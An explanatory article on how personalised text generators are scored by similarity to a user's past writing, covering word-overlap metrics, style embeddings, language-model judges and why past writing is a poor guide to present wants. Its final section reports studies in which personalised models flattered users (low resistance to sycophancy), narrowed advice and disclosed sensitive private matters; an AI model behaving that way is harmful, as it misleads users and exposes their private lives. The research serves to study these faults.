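# Goodhart's law in personalised writing: when text is scored by its similarity to the user's past writing

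## What does it mean to score personalised text by similarity to past writing?

Personalised text generation means producing text adapted to a particular user, often to be sent in that user's name. Suppose a user wants to turn down a supplier's offer by e-mail. She types a one-line instruction, and an assistant built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) drafts the message. A second program then compares the draft with the e-mails she sent over the past year and gives it a similarity score. The score is high if the draft opens with her usual greeting, keeps to her usual sentence length and uses her favourite words, and lower if the draft is stiffer or chattier. The stored collection of texts she has written or sent is called her history.

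The target is a text that the user wants now, for a particular reader and purpose. Developers use the similarity score as a measurable proxy for that target. The score may misjudge how much a text sounds like the user, and even a text that does sound like her may not be the one she wants to send. Goodhart's law adds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the original version in 1975, when he remarked that regularities in economic data tend to break down once a central bank relies on them to steer the economy. For personalised writing, the question is when a higher similarity score stops indicating a text that the user wants more.

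Gmail can already draft e-mails based on a user's past mail. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (7 May 2026), the "Help me write" feature can match the tone and style of the user's earlier e-mails and fill in facts from their mail and files. Suggested uses include answers to customers, grant proposals, and letters between teachers and parents. On its help page, Google adds that users don't need to ask for this matching explicitly. Another feature, described in Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, offers one-click replies in the user's own style. On 10 November, Google (2026) extended "Help me write" to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite for companies and schools, but without the personalisation. Google does not describe in these announcements how it tests whether a draft matches the user's style, so Gmail is evidence that people now draft this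 way, but not of how such drafts are scored.

### Why developers compare instead of asking

The obvious alternative is to ask the user. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, observes that only the target user can accurately judge whether a text fits that user's preferences and needs. But people read slowly and have limited time. A developer who wants to compare ten versions of an assistant on a thousand messages needs ten thousand judgements from the people who would send those messages, and needs new judgements after every change to the system.

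Testing against old texts takes almost no effort from the user. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) describe an e-mail assistant that runs on the user's own computer, which they tested on the mail of nine people, with between 150 and 742 messages each. They had a language model read every old e-mail and write a short instruction that might have led to it. They could then give the assistant that instruction and compare its draft with what the person really wrote. They kept a fifth of each person's messages out of training for these tests. Four of the nine people were employees of Enron, the energy company whose mail a US regulator released, so their messages could be used without asking them anything.

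Papers differ in how openly they acknowledge substituting a proxy for the target. *PrefReward* (2026), which presents a method for learning a user's preferences, defines the text the user actually wrote as the "desired personalized response", so the proxy and the target are the same by definition. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) treats the user's true valuation of a draft as unobservable and uses word overlap with a user-written text as a proxy for it. Separating the two is more accurate, because the message someone sent was one they were willing to send that day, but it may not have been the only one they would have accepted, or the best.

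### Two things to compare a draft with

A held-out text is one the user wrote for a given task, which the developer hides from the system and later uses to score its output. If the user in the example had already declined the supplier's offer herself, her message could serve as the held-out text, and the score would measure how close the draft came to it. Comparing the draft with her whole history measures only how much it resembles her writing in general. Held-out texts are available only in tests, because when she asks for a new e-mail, she has not written it yet. A live system can therefore compare its draft only with her history.

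Either comparison can work on words or on embeddings. ROUGE, a family of scores, counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Style embeddings should be similar for texts by the same author, whatever the topic. Cosine similarity treats two embeddings as arrows and measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) combines these measures in one score that compares a rewritten post with its original. The score gives equal weight to the cosine similarity of the two texts' style embeddings, the cosine similarity of two embeddings that represent their meaning, and their overlap in single words.

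*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) applied both comparisons to the same e-mails. In its system, PerFine, one language model drafts a text and another criticises it against the user's earlier writing, over several rounds. The e-mail test had 27 writing tasks from 19 authors. Other language models acted as judges, rating each result against the e-mail the author had actually written and, separately, against the author's past e-mails. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, PerFine averaged 0.420 against the real e-mail, compared with 0.362 for a simpler system that drafts once; against past e-mails the figures were 0.677 and 0.636. With Gemma-3-27B as judge, PerFine's lead was 0.020 against the real e-mail and only 0.002 against past ones. All three judges rated PerFine higher on both comparisons, but the size of its lead depended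 on the comparison, and the test was small. Maram and colleagues consider similarity to past writing the stronger sign of personalisation, since any one text is a single sample of how a person writes.

Revising a draft to match a user's past writing can also make it less similar to something else the user wrote. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had a language model list a user's habits from four earlier texts, write a draft, and revise it twice towards that list, while scoring its own revision against the old texts. They then measured word overlap with a held-out text by the same user. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revision lowered the overlap in 8 of 9 comparisons, while with two other models it raised the overlap in 13 of 18. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek's overlap probably fell because its drafts already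 shared many words with the held-out text, and revision replaced some of these with phrases from the user's other documents. The changes were small, at most about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge model that saw the held-out texts rated the style of DeepSeek's abstracts and reviews higher after revision, so the loss was more in wording than in style.

In one example from Patel and colleagues, a researcher's four earlier abstracts were impersonal, so the model put personal pronouns on the list of things to avoid. In the abstract that had been held out, the same researcher wrote "we propose" and "we derive". A reviser that followed the list would have made the text more like the researcher's earlier abstracts but less like what the researcher chose to write that time.

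### Reporting, choosing and training

A developer can use a similarity score only to report the quality of finished drafts, without changing any draft because of it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues reported word overlap with the real e-mail in this way, alongside MAUVE, a score for how closely a body of generated text as a whole resembles a body of authentic text. But a developer who keeps whichever version of the assistant scores best is already selecting by the score.

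In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts for the same instruction, a program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested this with up to 64 drafts per task. When the evaluation score itself picked the winner, the best available match kept improving up to 64 drafts. Selecting this way is possible only in a test, because the score requires the held-out text. The paper also tried general-purpose reward models, which predict what people in general prefer. The best of these achieved at most 23 per cent of the possible improvement.

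Their remedy was a small ranking program that learned to predict each draft's ROUGE-L score against the text the user really wrote. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The program was trained on existing texts without user ratings, and in live use it needs no held-out text. It beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. It also beat them on BLEU, another word-overlap score. ROUGE-L and BLEU agreed on the best of the 64 drafts in only 12 to 37 per cent of cases, so the BLEU result is a fair sign that the program had learned more than the quirks of one formula.

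In this experiment, a text scores higher when it shares more words with the user's own text. The general reward models did worse on that measure, but they score text on other qualities, so we can't conclude that users would have liked their choices less. Ma and colleagues leave a human study for future work.

Using the score to train a model has a larger effect than using it to choose between drafts, because training changes the model and therefore every later draft. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a model that writes stories in the style of classic authors and is trained with style similarity as the reward. The paper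 requires, among other things, that the reward rise gradually as the imitation improves, and that the examples used to build it not leak topic cues, which would permit "superficial shortcut solutions". The researchers evidently expected that a score good enough for measuring similarity might not be good enough for training.

Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, applied this kind of training to e-mail. They replayed the correspondence of eight Enron users in chronological order. A language model drafted each reply, and a small controller decided whether to keep the draft, edit it lightly or rewrite it from scratch. When the replay reached the person's real reply, the controller received a reward based on how far its decision had moved the draft towards that reply on 20 features of style. The reward trained only the controller, not the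 language model. On 216 test e-mails, the full system's style error was about 15 per cent lower than that of a system that was only given similar past exchanges. It is unclear how much the reward contributed, because switching off the controller's learning made no statistically reliable difference. Hong and Li acknowledge that other replies might have suited just as well as the recorded one. They did not measure the users' satisfaction or any saving in editing, and they write that an improvement on the rewarded score still needs confirmation from human judges.

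## How is similarity measured, and how well do the measures recognise a writer?

Hong and Li compared texts by features of style. Other researchers count shared words, compare embeddings, estimate who wrote a text, or ask a language model to judge. These measures often disagree, and they are least reliable for choosing between two machine drafts of the same message, which is the task developers most need them for.

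### Word overlap

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a draft shares with a held-out text. Precision is the share of the draft's words that also occur in the held-out text, and recall is the share of the held-out text's words that also occur in the draft. The score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L with the longest shared sequence of words. BLEU measures precision for sequences of one to four words and penalises drafts that are too short. METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of the same word, and gives more weight to recall than to precision.

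Suppose the user replied to an invitation with "Thanks, Tuesday at ten works for me", and an assistant drafts "Thanks, Tuesday at ten never works for me". The draft contains all seven of the user's words plus one more, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1, its precision 7/8 and its F1 0.93, although it declines an appointment the user accepted. Another draft, "Yes, see you then on Tuesday", accepts the appointment but shares only the word "Tuesday" with the user's reply, so its precision is 1/6, its recall 1/7 and its F1 0.15. ROUGE-L gives the two drafts the same scores as ROUGE-1, and ROUGE-2 gives 0.77 to the draft that declines and 0 to the one that accepts.

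Two widely used benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks), LaMP and LongLaMP, score writing by word overlap. LaMP uses ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L to score short texts, such as news headlines, titles of scholarly papers and reworded tweets. LongLaMP adds METEOR and covers longer texts, such as abstracts, product reviews and e-mails. The paper *LongLaMP* (2024) reported that giving models access to a user's earlier texts raised ROUGE-1 scores by 30 per cent on average.

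Researchers still used these scores in 2026. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), *Less Is Personal* (2026) and *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) all report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on LaMP's writing tasks. In *PLUME*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use both benchmarks and call ROUGE and METEOR a "standard set of automatic metrics". The differences in score between methods can be tiny. On product reviews, their method beat its closest rival on ROUGE-1 by 0.4423 to 0.4416 but lost to it on ROUGE-L by 0.2460 to 0.2481, so which method ranked higher depended on the formula. Some papers now add other checks. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) reports ROUGE and METEOR alongside two language-model judges and a small study with human raters.

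Developers have also used these scores to train systems. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) used ROUGE-1 as the reward for training the component that chooses which of a user's old texts to give the language model. A draft like "never works for me" would have produced a high reward.

### Style embeddings

Word overlap depends on what a text is about as much as on how its author writes. Style embeddings are meant to capture only how the author writes. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model, LUAR. In each training step, the model receives two collections of texts from each of 128 authors and turns each collection into a list of 512 numbers. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that two collections by the same author get a higher cosine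 similarity than collections by different authors. After training, the model can compare texts by authors who were not in its training data. LUAR is still in use. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026) compared several versions of it with other models on reviews from a pool of 2,114 authors.

Because this procedure doesn't define style, the model can use any feature that separates authors, and subject matter is often the easiest. If one person always writes about cycling and another about baking, the model can tell them apart without learning anything about their sentences. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes the usual hope that training on a wide variety of authors will push the model towards lasting features such as style rather than changing ones such as topic. A more direct remedy is to choose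 the training pairs carefully. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, notes that the model can learn topic when the different-author examples come from unrelated discussions, and describes work that took them from the same conversation instead.

How well LUAR works depends on the kind of text. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested whether the right author appeared among the model's eight best matches. A version trained on comments by a million Reddit users succeeded for 66 per cent of Reddit test cases. A version trained on Amazon reviews succeeded for 83 per cent on Amazon but only 24 per cent on Reddit. They concluded that such models are not universal, and suggested that the Reddit version worked better on other kinds of text partly because Reddit users write about more topics. They didn't test e-mail, so a developer who scores e-mails with LUAR can't assume that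 these results apply.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, tried to separate style from content by writing the training examples to order. They picked 40 features of style, such as contractions, active voice and polite tone, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The two sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but only one has the feature, or has more of it. The model then learns from sets of three texts: a starting text *a*, a text *p* with the same feature but other content, and a text *n* without the feature, which in half of the cases has the same content as *a*. The penalty in training is

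max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + 0.1),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. It falls to zero once *n* lies farther from *a* than *p* does by a fixed margin. For the final model they mixed these examples half and half with real texts by the same and by different authors.

In one test, several models had to choose between two candidate texts, one that matched the style of a starting text and one that matched its content. LUAR chose the style match in 3 per cent of cases, an earlier embedding with controls for topic in 22 per cent, and StyleDistance in 29 per cent. Random guessing would choose it in 50 per cent, so even the best of these models usually chose the content match. On a version of the task without that conflict, StyleDistance was right 87 per cent of the time and LUAR 86 per cent. Style embeddings therefore detect style, but a shared subject can easily outweigh it.

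### Authorship attribution

A cosine similarity of 0.5 means little unless one knows what scores same-author and different-author pairs normally get. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) reports these scores for LUAR on the posts of 50 bloggers. With five posts on each side, the average similarity was 0.756 for the same blogger and 0.626 for two different ones. A random same-author pair scored higher than a random different-author pair 96 per cent of the time. With one post on each side, this fell to 76 per cent. A single draft e-mail is closer to the one-post case, and is often shorter than a blog post.

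Sawant then had a language model write 1,000 posts, most of them with information about how the target blogger writes. Their average similarity to the target's real posts was between 0.484 and 0.508, depending on the method. By this measure, the drafts resembled their target less than a randomly chosen other blogger did. LUAR may simply react to machine text. Sawant replies that it was still very good at distinguishing machine drafts with the same target from those with different targets. This is some evidence that LUAR picked up more than machine origin, but the prompts summarised each blogger's own posts, so drafts for the same blogger may also have shared subjects. The signal was much weaker when the drafts were compared with real posts. *PersonalBench* (2026), Sawant's longer account of the same experiment, reports an average similarity of 0.497 to the right blogger and 0.459 to a wrong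 one.

A language model can also attribute authorship. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) treated personalisation as a question of authorship. Their method, AuPEL, gives a language model some of the user's earlier texts and two drafts, and asks which draft the same author is more likely to have written. It needs no held-out text. Because the answer can depend on which draft comes first, they repeated each comparison 40 times, reversing the order in half of them. They asked about quality and relevance separately, so that a draft would not count as personal merely because it was fluent.

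AuPEL picked the user's text over one written by the language model T5 XXL about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for trained human raters. But T5 XXL was far weaker than current models, and a judge could have got many of these comparisons right by spotting the machine text without recognising the user.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because a machine wrote both drafts. Wang and colleagues gave the same model the same task twice, once with the user's own history and once with a stranger's. AuPEL rated the draft based on the user's history more personal in 68.3 per cent of cases and the other in 26.8 per cent, with ties in the rest. So it can detect whose history a system used, though far from perfectly. In a further test, they kept the user's history and swapped only the task, usually the title of the review or e-mail. AuPEL rated the original draft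 more personal in 68.2 per cent of cases, almost the same share as before. They explain that titles also carry an author's style. AuPEL may also have relied partly on subject matter to recognise the author, a weakness it would share with style embeddings.

### Language models as judges

AuPEL's judge gives a preference, and its reasons can be hard to check. *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) splits the judgement into smaller steps. A language model first lists the points that the draft and the held-out text make, with the sentences that support each one. It then looks for matching points and decides separately whether the supporting sentences for each match agree in content and in style. In the version that worked best, a match scores 1 if the sentences agree in both, 0.5 if they agree in only one, and 0 otherwise. Precision averages these scores over the draft's points and recall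 over the held-out text's points, and the two combine into an F1 score, as in ROUGE.

ExPerT should do better than ROUGE on the appointment example. If the model finds one point in each text, the answer about Tuesday, then "never works for me" fails on content and gets at most 0.5, while "Yes, see you then on Tuesday" agrees in content and gets at least 0.5. But unlike AuPEL, ExPerT needs a held-out text, so it works only in tests.

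To compare ExPerT with other measures, Salemi and colleagues showed people two drafts and the user's real text, and asked which draft was closer in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority in 74 per cent of cases, ROUGE-L in 50 per cent, and BLEU and METEOR in 47 per cent each, so the word-overlap measures did about as well as chance. The study deliberately used only cases in which the measures disagreed, 100 in all, so word overlap may well do better on ordinary drafts. ExPerT's agreement was 62 per cent when it scored only style and 71 per cent when it scored only content, so the raters judged similarity largely by content.

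Simpler judges have serious weaknesses. In the same paper, a judge built on Gemma 2 changed its verdict in 88 per cent of comparisons when the two drafts swapped places. Sawant's judge read ten of a blogger's posts, wrote five yes-or-no criteria about style, and applied them to new texts. When he repeated this for the same blogger, the sets of criteria overlapped by only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bloggers' own posts met 43 per cent of the criteria, while drafts based on a machine-written style profile met 54 per cent. He attributes the drafts' higher score to circularity, because one language model had written the profile and another had written the criteria in much the same way.

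The prompt for a draft can also distort a judge's verdict. When Sawant used the first sentence of the blogger's real post as the prompt, the judge attributed half of the unpersonalised drafts to the blogger, compared with 22 per cent when the prompt was a neutral summary. The drafts had picked up some of the blogger's vocabulary and punctuation from the first sentence, which raised the score without any personalisation.

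Whether a judge or an embedding did better in this test depended on the kind of text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) asked both to pick the real continuation of a text over one written by GPT-4o. Overall, a style embedding was right 82 per cent of the time and GPT-4o, acting as judge, 68 per cent. In fiction, GPT-4o was right 96 per cent of the time and the embedding 70 per cent, while in transcripts of speech the embedding was always right and GPT-4o only a third of the time. The task was to tell a person from a machine, so the results don't show how well either would tell two people apart.

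Sawant also checked whether his measures agreed on the 1,000 blog posts. The correlations between LUAR, the judge's questions and a comparison of common function words such as "the" and "of" were all close to zero (below 0.07), so at most one of the three can have measured likeness well in that experiment.

### Comparing the measures on the same texts

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these measures on the same 636 instances from eight kinds of writing: e-mails, blogs, food reviews, Reddit posts, news reports, scientific abstracts, song lyrics and short stories. In each instance, the measure was used to choose which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a reference text by one author.

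In the domain test, one candidate was another text by the same author and the other was a different kind of text by someone else, for example an e-mail against a song lyric. In the author test, both candidates were the same kind of text, but only one was by the author of the reference. In the machine-draft test, GPT-4o wrote both candidates for the same request, once with a sample of the author's writing and once without. The correct answer was the draft written with the sample.

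| Measure | Domain test | Author test | Machine-draft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| METEOR | 0.783 | 0.654 | 0.547 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.613 |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| Best weighted combination | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.693 |

Every measure in the table did worse on the author test than on the domain test, and worse again on machine drafts. StyleDistance declined the most. Its cosine similarity to the reference was higher for the correct candidate than for the other by an average of 0.19 in the domain test, 0.05 in the author test and only 0.01 for machine drafts. BLEU did better than StyleDistance on the two harder tests, which surprised Jangra and colleagues. They think word overlap benefits from longer texts, where an author's frequent habits have more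 chance to appear. The judges' accuracy varied widely with model size. The smallest model scored below chance, partly because it often answered "both" or "none", which counted as wrong.

Combining measures helped a little. The best combination, which weighted the votes of BLEU, ROUGE-1, StyleDistance and GPT-4.1 by their accuracy, averaged 0.821 over the three tests, compared with 0.815 for GPT-4.1 alone. On machine drafts, the best combinations reached 0.69 to 0.70, compared with 0.678. That gain is at most about a dozen instances out of 636, and part of it may be luck, since these were the best of many combinations. The gain was clearer without language models. A weighted vote then averaged 0.780, compared with 0.733 for BLEU, the best single measure of that kind.

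The machine-draft test matters most for personalisation because it resembles the choice a developer faces. The drafts in best-of-n selection share a subject and many of the model's habits, so they differ only slightly in how much they sound like the user. The measures were weakest at detecting these small differences. A single judgement by GPT-4.1 was wrong about one time in three. A developer can still compare two systems by averaging over many texts, but this doesn't help a user who receives only one draft.

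The low scores are partly due to the test itself. It counted the draft GPT-4o wrote after seeing the author's writing as the correct answer, whether or not GPT-4o had made good use of that writing. Jangra and colleagues found that the personalised drafts often lacked features such as an author's ellipses, unusual capitals or slang. If neither draft sounds like the author, even a perfect measure would do no better than chance.

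E-mail was among the hardest material. On the Enron messages, the best combination did only slightly better than chance in both the author test and the machine-draft test. Jangra and colleagues note that these texts are short and that employees of one company write in a similar way. A measure that works well on reviews or stories may therefore be of little use to a developer evaluating an assistant for office e-mail.

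### Recognising an author and recognising a wanted text

Even a perfect measure of authorship would not show whether a draft does what the user wants. The user turning down a supplier's offer, for example, could send a warm refusal that leaves room for future business or a curt one that ends the discussion, and she has written both kinds before. The measure would identify both as hers and give her no reason to prefer either. It would also identify as hers a message she regretted sending. Someone who writes in a second language may want a draft that is more fluent than anything they have written before, but the measure would give it a lower score because of that fluency.

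Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by judging relevance and quality separately from personalisation. They give the example of a book review that mentions how much the user's small daughter likes a toy, which is personal but useless. But both supplier e-mails could be relevant, fluent and recognisably hers. Her choice between them depends on what she hopes to get from the supplier next year, which may not appear in her old messages.

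In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, outside readers agreed more on which draft matched an author's style than on which draft they would use. Three people compared each pair of drafts, one personalised and one not, and chose which better covered the requested content, which better matched the author's style, and which they would use if they had to write the text themselves. Their agreement was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on usefulness. With five possible answers, chance agreement would be about 0.2. When the same people judged a smaller set a month later, agreement was again highest on content and lowest on usefulness, at 0.736, 0.615 and 0.385.

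These figures describe agreement among readers, not between readers and the automatic measures. None of the readers had written the original texts, so the study can't show which drafts the original writers would have chosen or whether they would have found the drafts like their own writing. The readers agreed least on which draft they would use, which is the question closest to the target. If people can largely agree on which draft matches an author's style and still disagree on which one they would use, a measure that perfectly reproduced their judgements of style would leave much of that choice unexplained.

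## Why can past writing be a poor guide to what its author wants now?

Suppose three people have each sent the same forty curt replies of a line or two. One likes brevity, another was typing on a phone, and the third wanted to be warmer but lacked the time. A long, friendly draft gets the same low similarity score for all three, because the score depends only on the draft and the past replies, but the third person might be delighted with it. Past writing can therefore differ from what its author wants now even before anyone uses the score to select drafts or train a model.

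### What shapes a text besides the writer's wants

Haste affects how people write e-mail. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, analysed 16 billion messages from the mailboxes of two million Yahoo users. The most common length for a reply was five words, and half of all replies had fewer than 43. On days when people received more mail, they answered a smaller share of it and wrote shorter replies. Morning messages got longer replies than afternoon or evening ones, and weekend messages got shorter replies than weekday ones.

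The device people write on also affects their writing. *On the Effect of Human-Computer Interfaces on Language Expression* (2015) reports that posts from desktop computers were typically 11 words longer than posts from phones. The comparison covers different people as well as different devices, so the device may not explain the whole difference.

Some of what looks like a user's personal style comes from the person she is writing to. Kooti and colleagues found that two people's messages grew more alike in content and style as their conversation went on. Past writing also reflects its author's skill and mistakes. Someone who never learned to refuse tactfully will have sent many blunt refusals, and a spelling mistake repeated for ten years helps to identify its author. If the user has already sent machine-written drafts, part of the history is not her own writing.

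Neither study asked people whether they would have liked to write more, and someone who answers in five words on a busy day may be content with that. But length varies with circumstances, so a history of short replies may or may not reflect what the author prefers.

### Why more text does not settle the question

A developer might hope that the ambiguity would disappear with enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it would not. They describe a person by two things. The first, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The second is a planner, *p*, which covers everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, haste and bias. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

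p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any *R*, some planner would turn that *R* into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. So the forty curt replies could come from a person who wants to be curt, to be warm or even to write in verse, given a suitable planner for each. More replies would not settle which, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

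When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wants together, and argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, the person plans perfectly and wants exactly what they do, so *R* is 1 for the action they take and 0 for every other. Scoring a draft against a held-out text comes close to this second assumption, because what the person wrote gets the highest score.

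Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also fails to separate a set of wants from its opposite. Someone who wants to be warm and tries to be, though imperfectly, would behave exactly like someone who wants to be cold but whose planning systematically defeats that want. The second description is barely more complex, since it needs little more than two extra minus signs.

The result depends on the choice of programming language, and the arguments that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones are mostly qualitative. The result also doesn't mean that nobody can know what another person wants, since people judge each other's wants all the time and often reach the same judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about wants and rationality that they could not have learned from observation alone.

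One common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often, with the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. On this assumption, forty curt replies are strong evidence that the writer likes brevity, because forty random mistakes are unlikely to all be in the same direction. But the third person in the example is short of time every time she writes, so someone using this method would be almost certain that she likes brevity, and would be wrong.

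Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *PersonaMem-v3* when they inferred people's interests from social media records. A user may skip a post because they dislike it, or because they are busy or distracted. The researchers therefore ignored single skips and counted only repeated skips of similar posts as dislike. Repeated skips are unlikely to come from a passing distraction, but they may still have a lasting cause other than dislike, such as a heavy workload.

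A more detailed assumption can specify how people fail to act on their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who hold false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate benefits. From a person's movements in a simple grid world, the model estimated their preferences, beliefs and biases together. A few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, so the model gave each set a probability. For e-mail, a developer could assume that people write less than they would like to when they use a phone or have a full inbox, and give those replies less weight. That would help the second and third people in the example. If the first person also writes on a phone, giving her replies less weight would be a mistake, and the replies alone would not reveal it.

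### Reading, recipients and change

Even a text written with time and skill may be the wrong model for the next one, because people may want to read something unlike what they write. A lawyer who drafts in long, careful clauses may want a summary in short, plain sentences. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, point out that people who ask an assistant a question read the answer rather than write it, so their own texts are not a standard for how it should sound.

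Their test separates how users write from what they like to read. Each simulated user writes in a certain style, for example enthusiastically, and a hidden random table decides what style of answer that user prefers, perhaps a persuasive one. Copying the user's style therefore gives no advantage on average. A small program could still learn from feedback on the answers which writing style went with which preference. With Qwen-3.5-27B, the personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones for 1.79 users for every user for whom they did worse. Real preferences aren't assigned at random, so the test can't show how much people's reading and writing preferences differ. But it does show that a user's past writing can help predict what they want even when imitating it would be useless.

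For text sent in the user's own name, the recipient matters more. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 papers and listed fourteen factors that affect a message's tone, including how well the writer knows the recipient, which of them has more power, and whether the message is a request, a complaint or an apology. If most of a user's sent mail is chat with close colleagues, comparing a draft with the whole history favours a chatty letter to the head of the company. Register can even change within one e-mail. A participant in their study who was asking a supervisor to pay for equipment wanted to open informally and then justify the cost in more formal language.

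In interviews with eight people, Yao and colleagues also found that users often did not know beforehand exactly what they wanted. They could tell that a draft felt wrong before they could say why, and their aims became clearer as they revised. A user's old messages cannot reflect preferences that the user formed only while writing the new one.

Yao and colleagues then built an e-mail assistant that asks about the recipient and the situation before it drafts. Sixteen people used it and rated the drafts 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for drafts they made with an ordinary chatbot and Gmail. Both systems used the same language model, but the assistant also had better editing tools, which may explain part of the difference. The study did not compare either system with one that imitates past mail.

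People change as well, and some ask for help because they want to write differently. A new manager may need a tone she never used as a junior employee, and a man whose colleagues find his e-mails rude may want to stop sounding like himself. For him, a high similarity score would mean that the assistant had not helped. People may also want help with messages they have rarely written. The participants in Yao and colleagues' interviews wrote e-mails that asked for higher pay, negotiated the order of authors on a paper or ended a collaboration. The researchers had compiled most of these scenarios, so they don't show how often people need to write such messages, but few people have sent many of them.

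### Old facts, old opinions and repeated phrases

Measures that compare words also reward old content. Suppose the user's earlier e-mails say "You can reach me at the Leeds office", and she has since moved to York. A draft that repeats the sentence gets a ROUGE-1 score of 1 against it, while the correct version, with "York" in place of "Leeds", gets 0.88. Adding a style embedding to the score would not correct the mistake, because changing the name of a city should hardly affect the embedding. If a user argued against remote work for years and then changed her mind, a draft that defends her old view overlaps more with her past writing. If a closing joke once pleased a customer, repeating it also raises the score of every later letter to him.

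Researchers have recently measured related faults in assistants that receive a user's profile, history or stored memories. These assistants were not trained to match the user's writing, and their answers were not selected for similarity to it, so the results are indirect evidence. They show how models misuse information about a user, but scoring by similarity could reduce these faults or make them worse.

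Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stop using a person's interest once it has ended. They built 200 composite users from more than a million records of social media activity, with GPT-5.5 filling in the details of their digital lives. Assistants then answered questions after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, had expired. GPT-5.5 still used the outdated interest in 25.7 per cent of its answers when it relied on a written summary it had kept of the user. It did so in 51.4 per cent when it relied on Mem0, a program that stores dated facts and retrieves those whose embeddings are closest to the question. Of these results, the Mem0 figure is the closest to a test of similarity scoring, because Mem0 selects facts by resemblance and an expired fact can resemble the question as closely as a current one.

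Content can also be true and current but out of place. In another of their tests, an assistant had to answer helpfully without bringing up a sensitive event in the user's life, such as a divorce or an illness. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private matters in 36.6 per cent of cases when it could read the user's whole history, and in 6.5 per cent when it had a written summary instead. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with the history or the summary, so the effect of a summary depends on the model.

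Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK. The models answered questions with no information about the user, with a ten-attribute profile that included age, job, health and preferences, with extracts from past conversations, or with both the profile and the extracts. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

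| What the test measured | No user information | Profile and past conversations | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping irrelevant personal details out | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Share of useful options mentioned | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

The first row covers questions whose answers are the same for every user, such as general-knowledge questions. The second covers what Wang and colleagues call preference narrowing. They put 100 requests for advice to the models on behalf of 50 invented users, pooled all the suggestions, and marked which would be useful to each user. When given a user's profile and past conversations, the models mentioned on average only 40 per cent of the suggestions useful to that user. The omissions varied with the user's sex, age and physical health.

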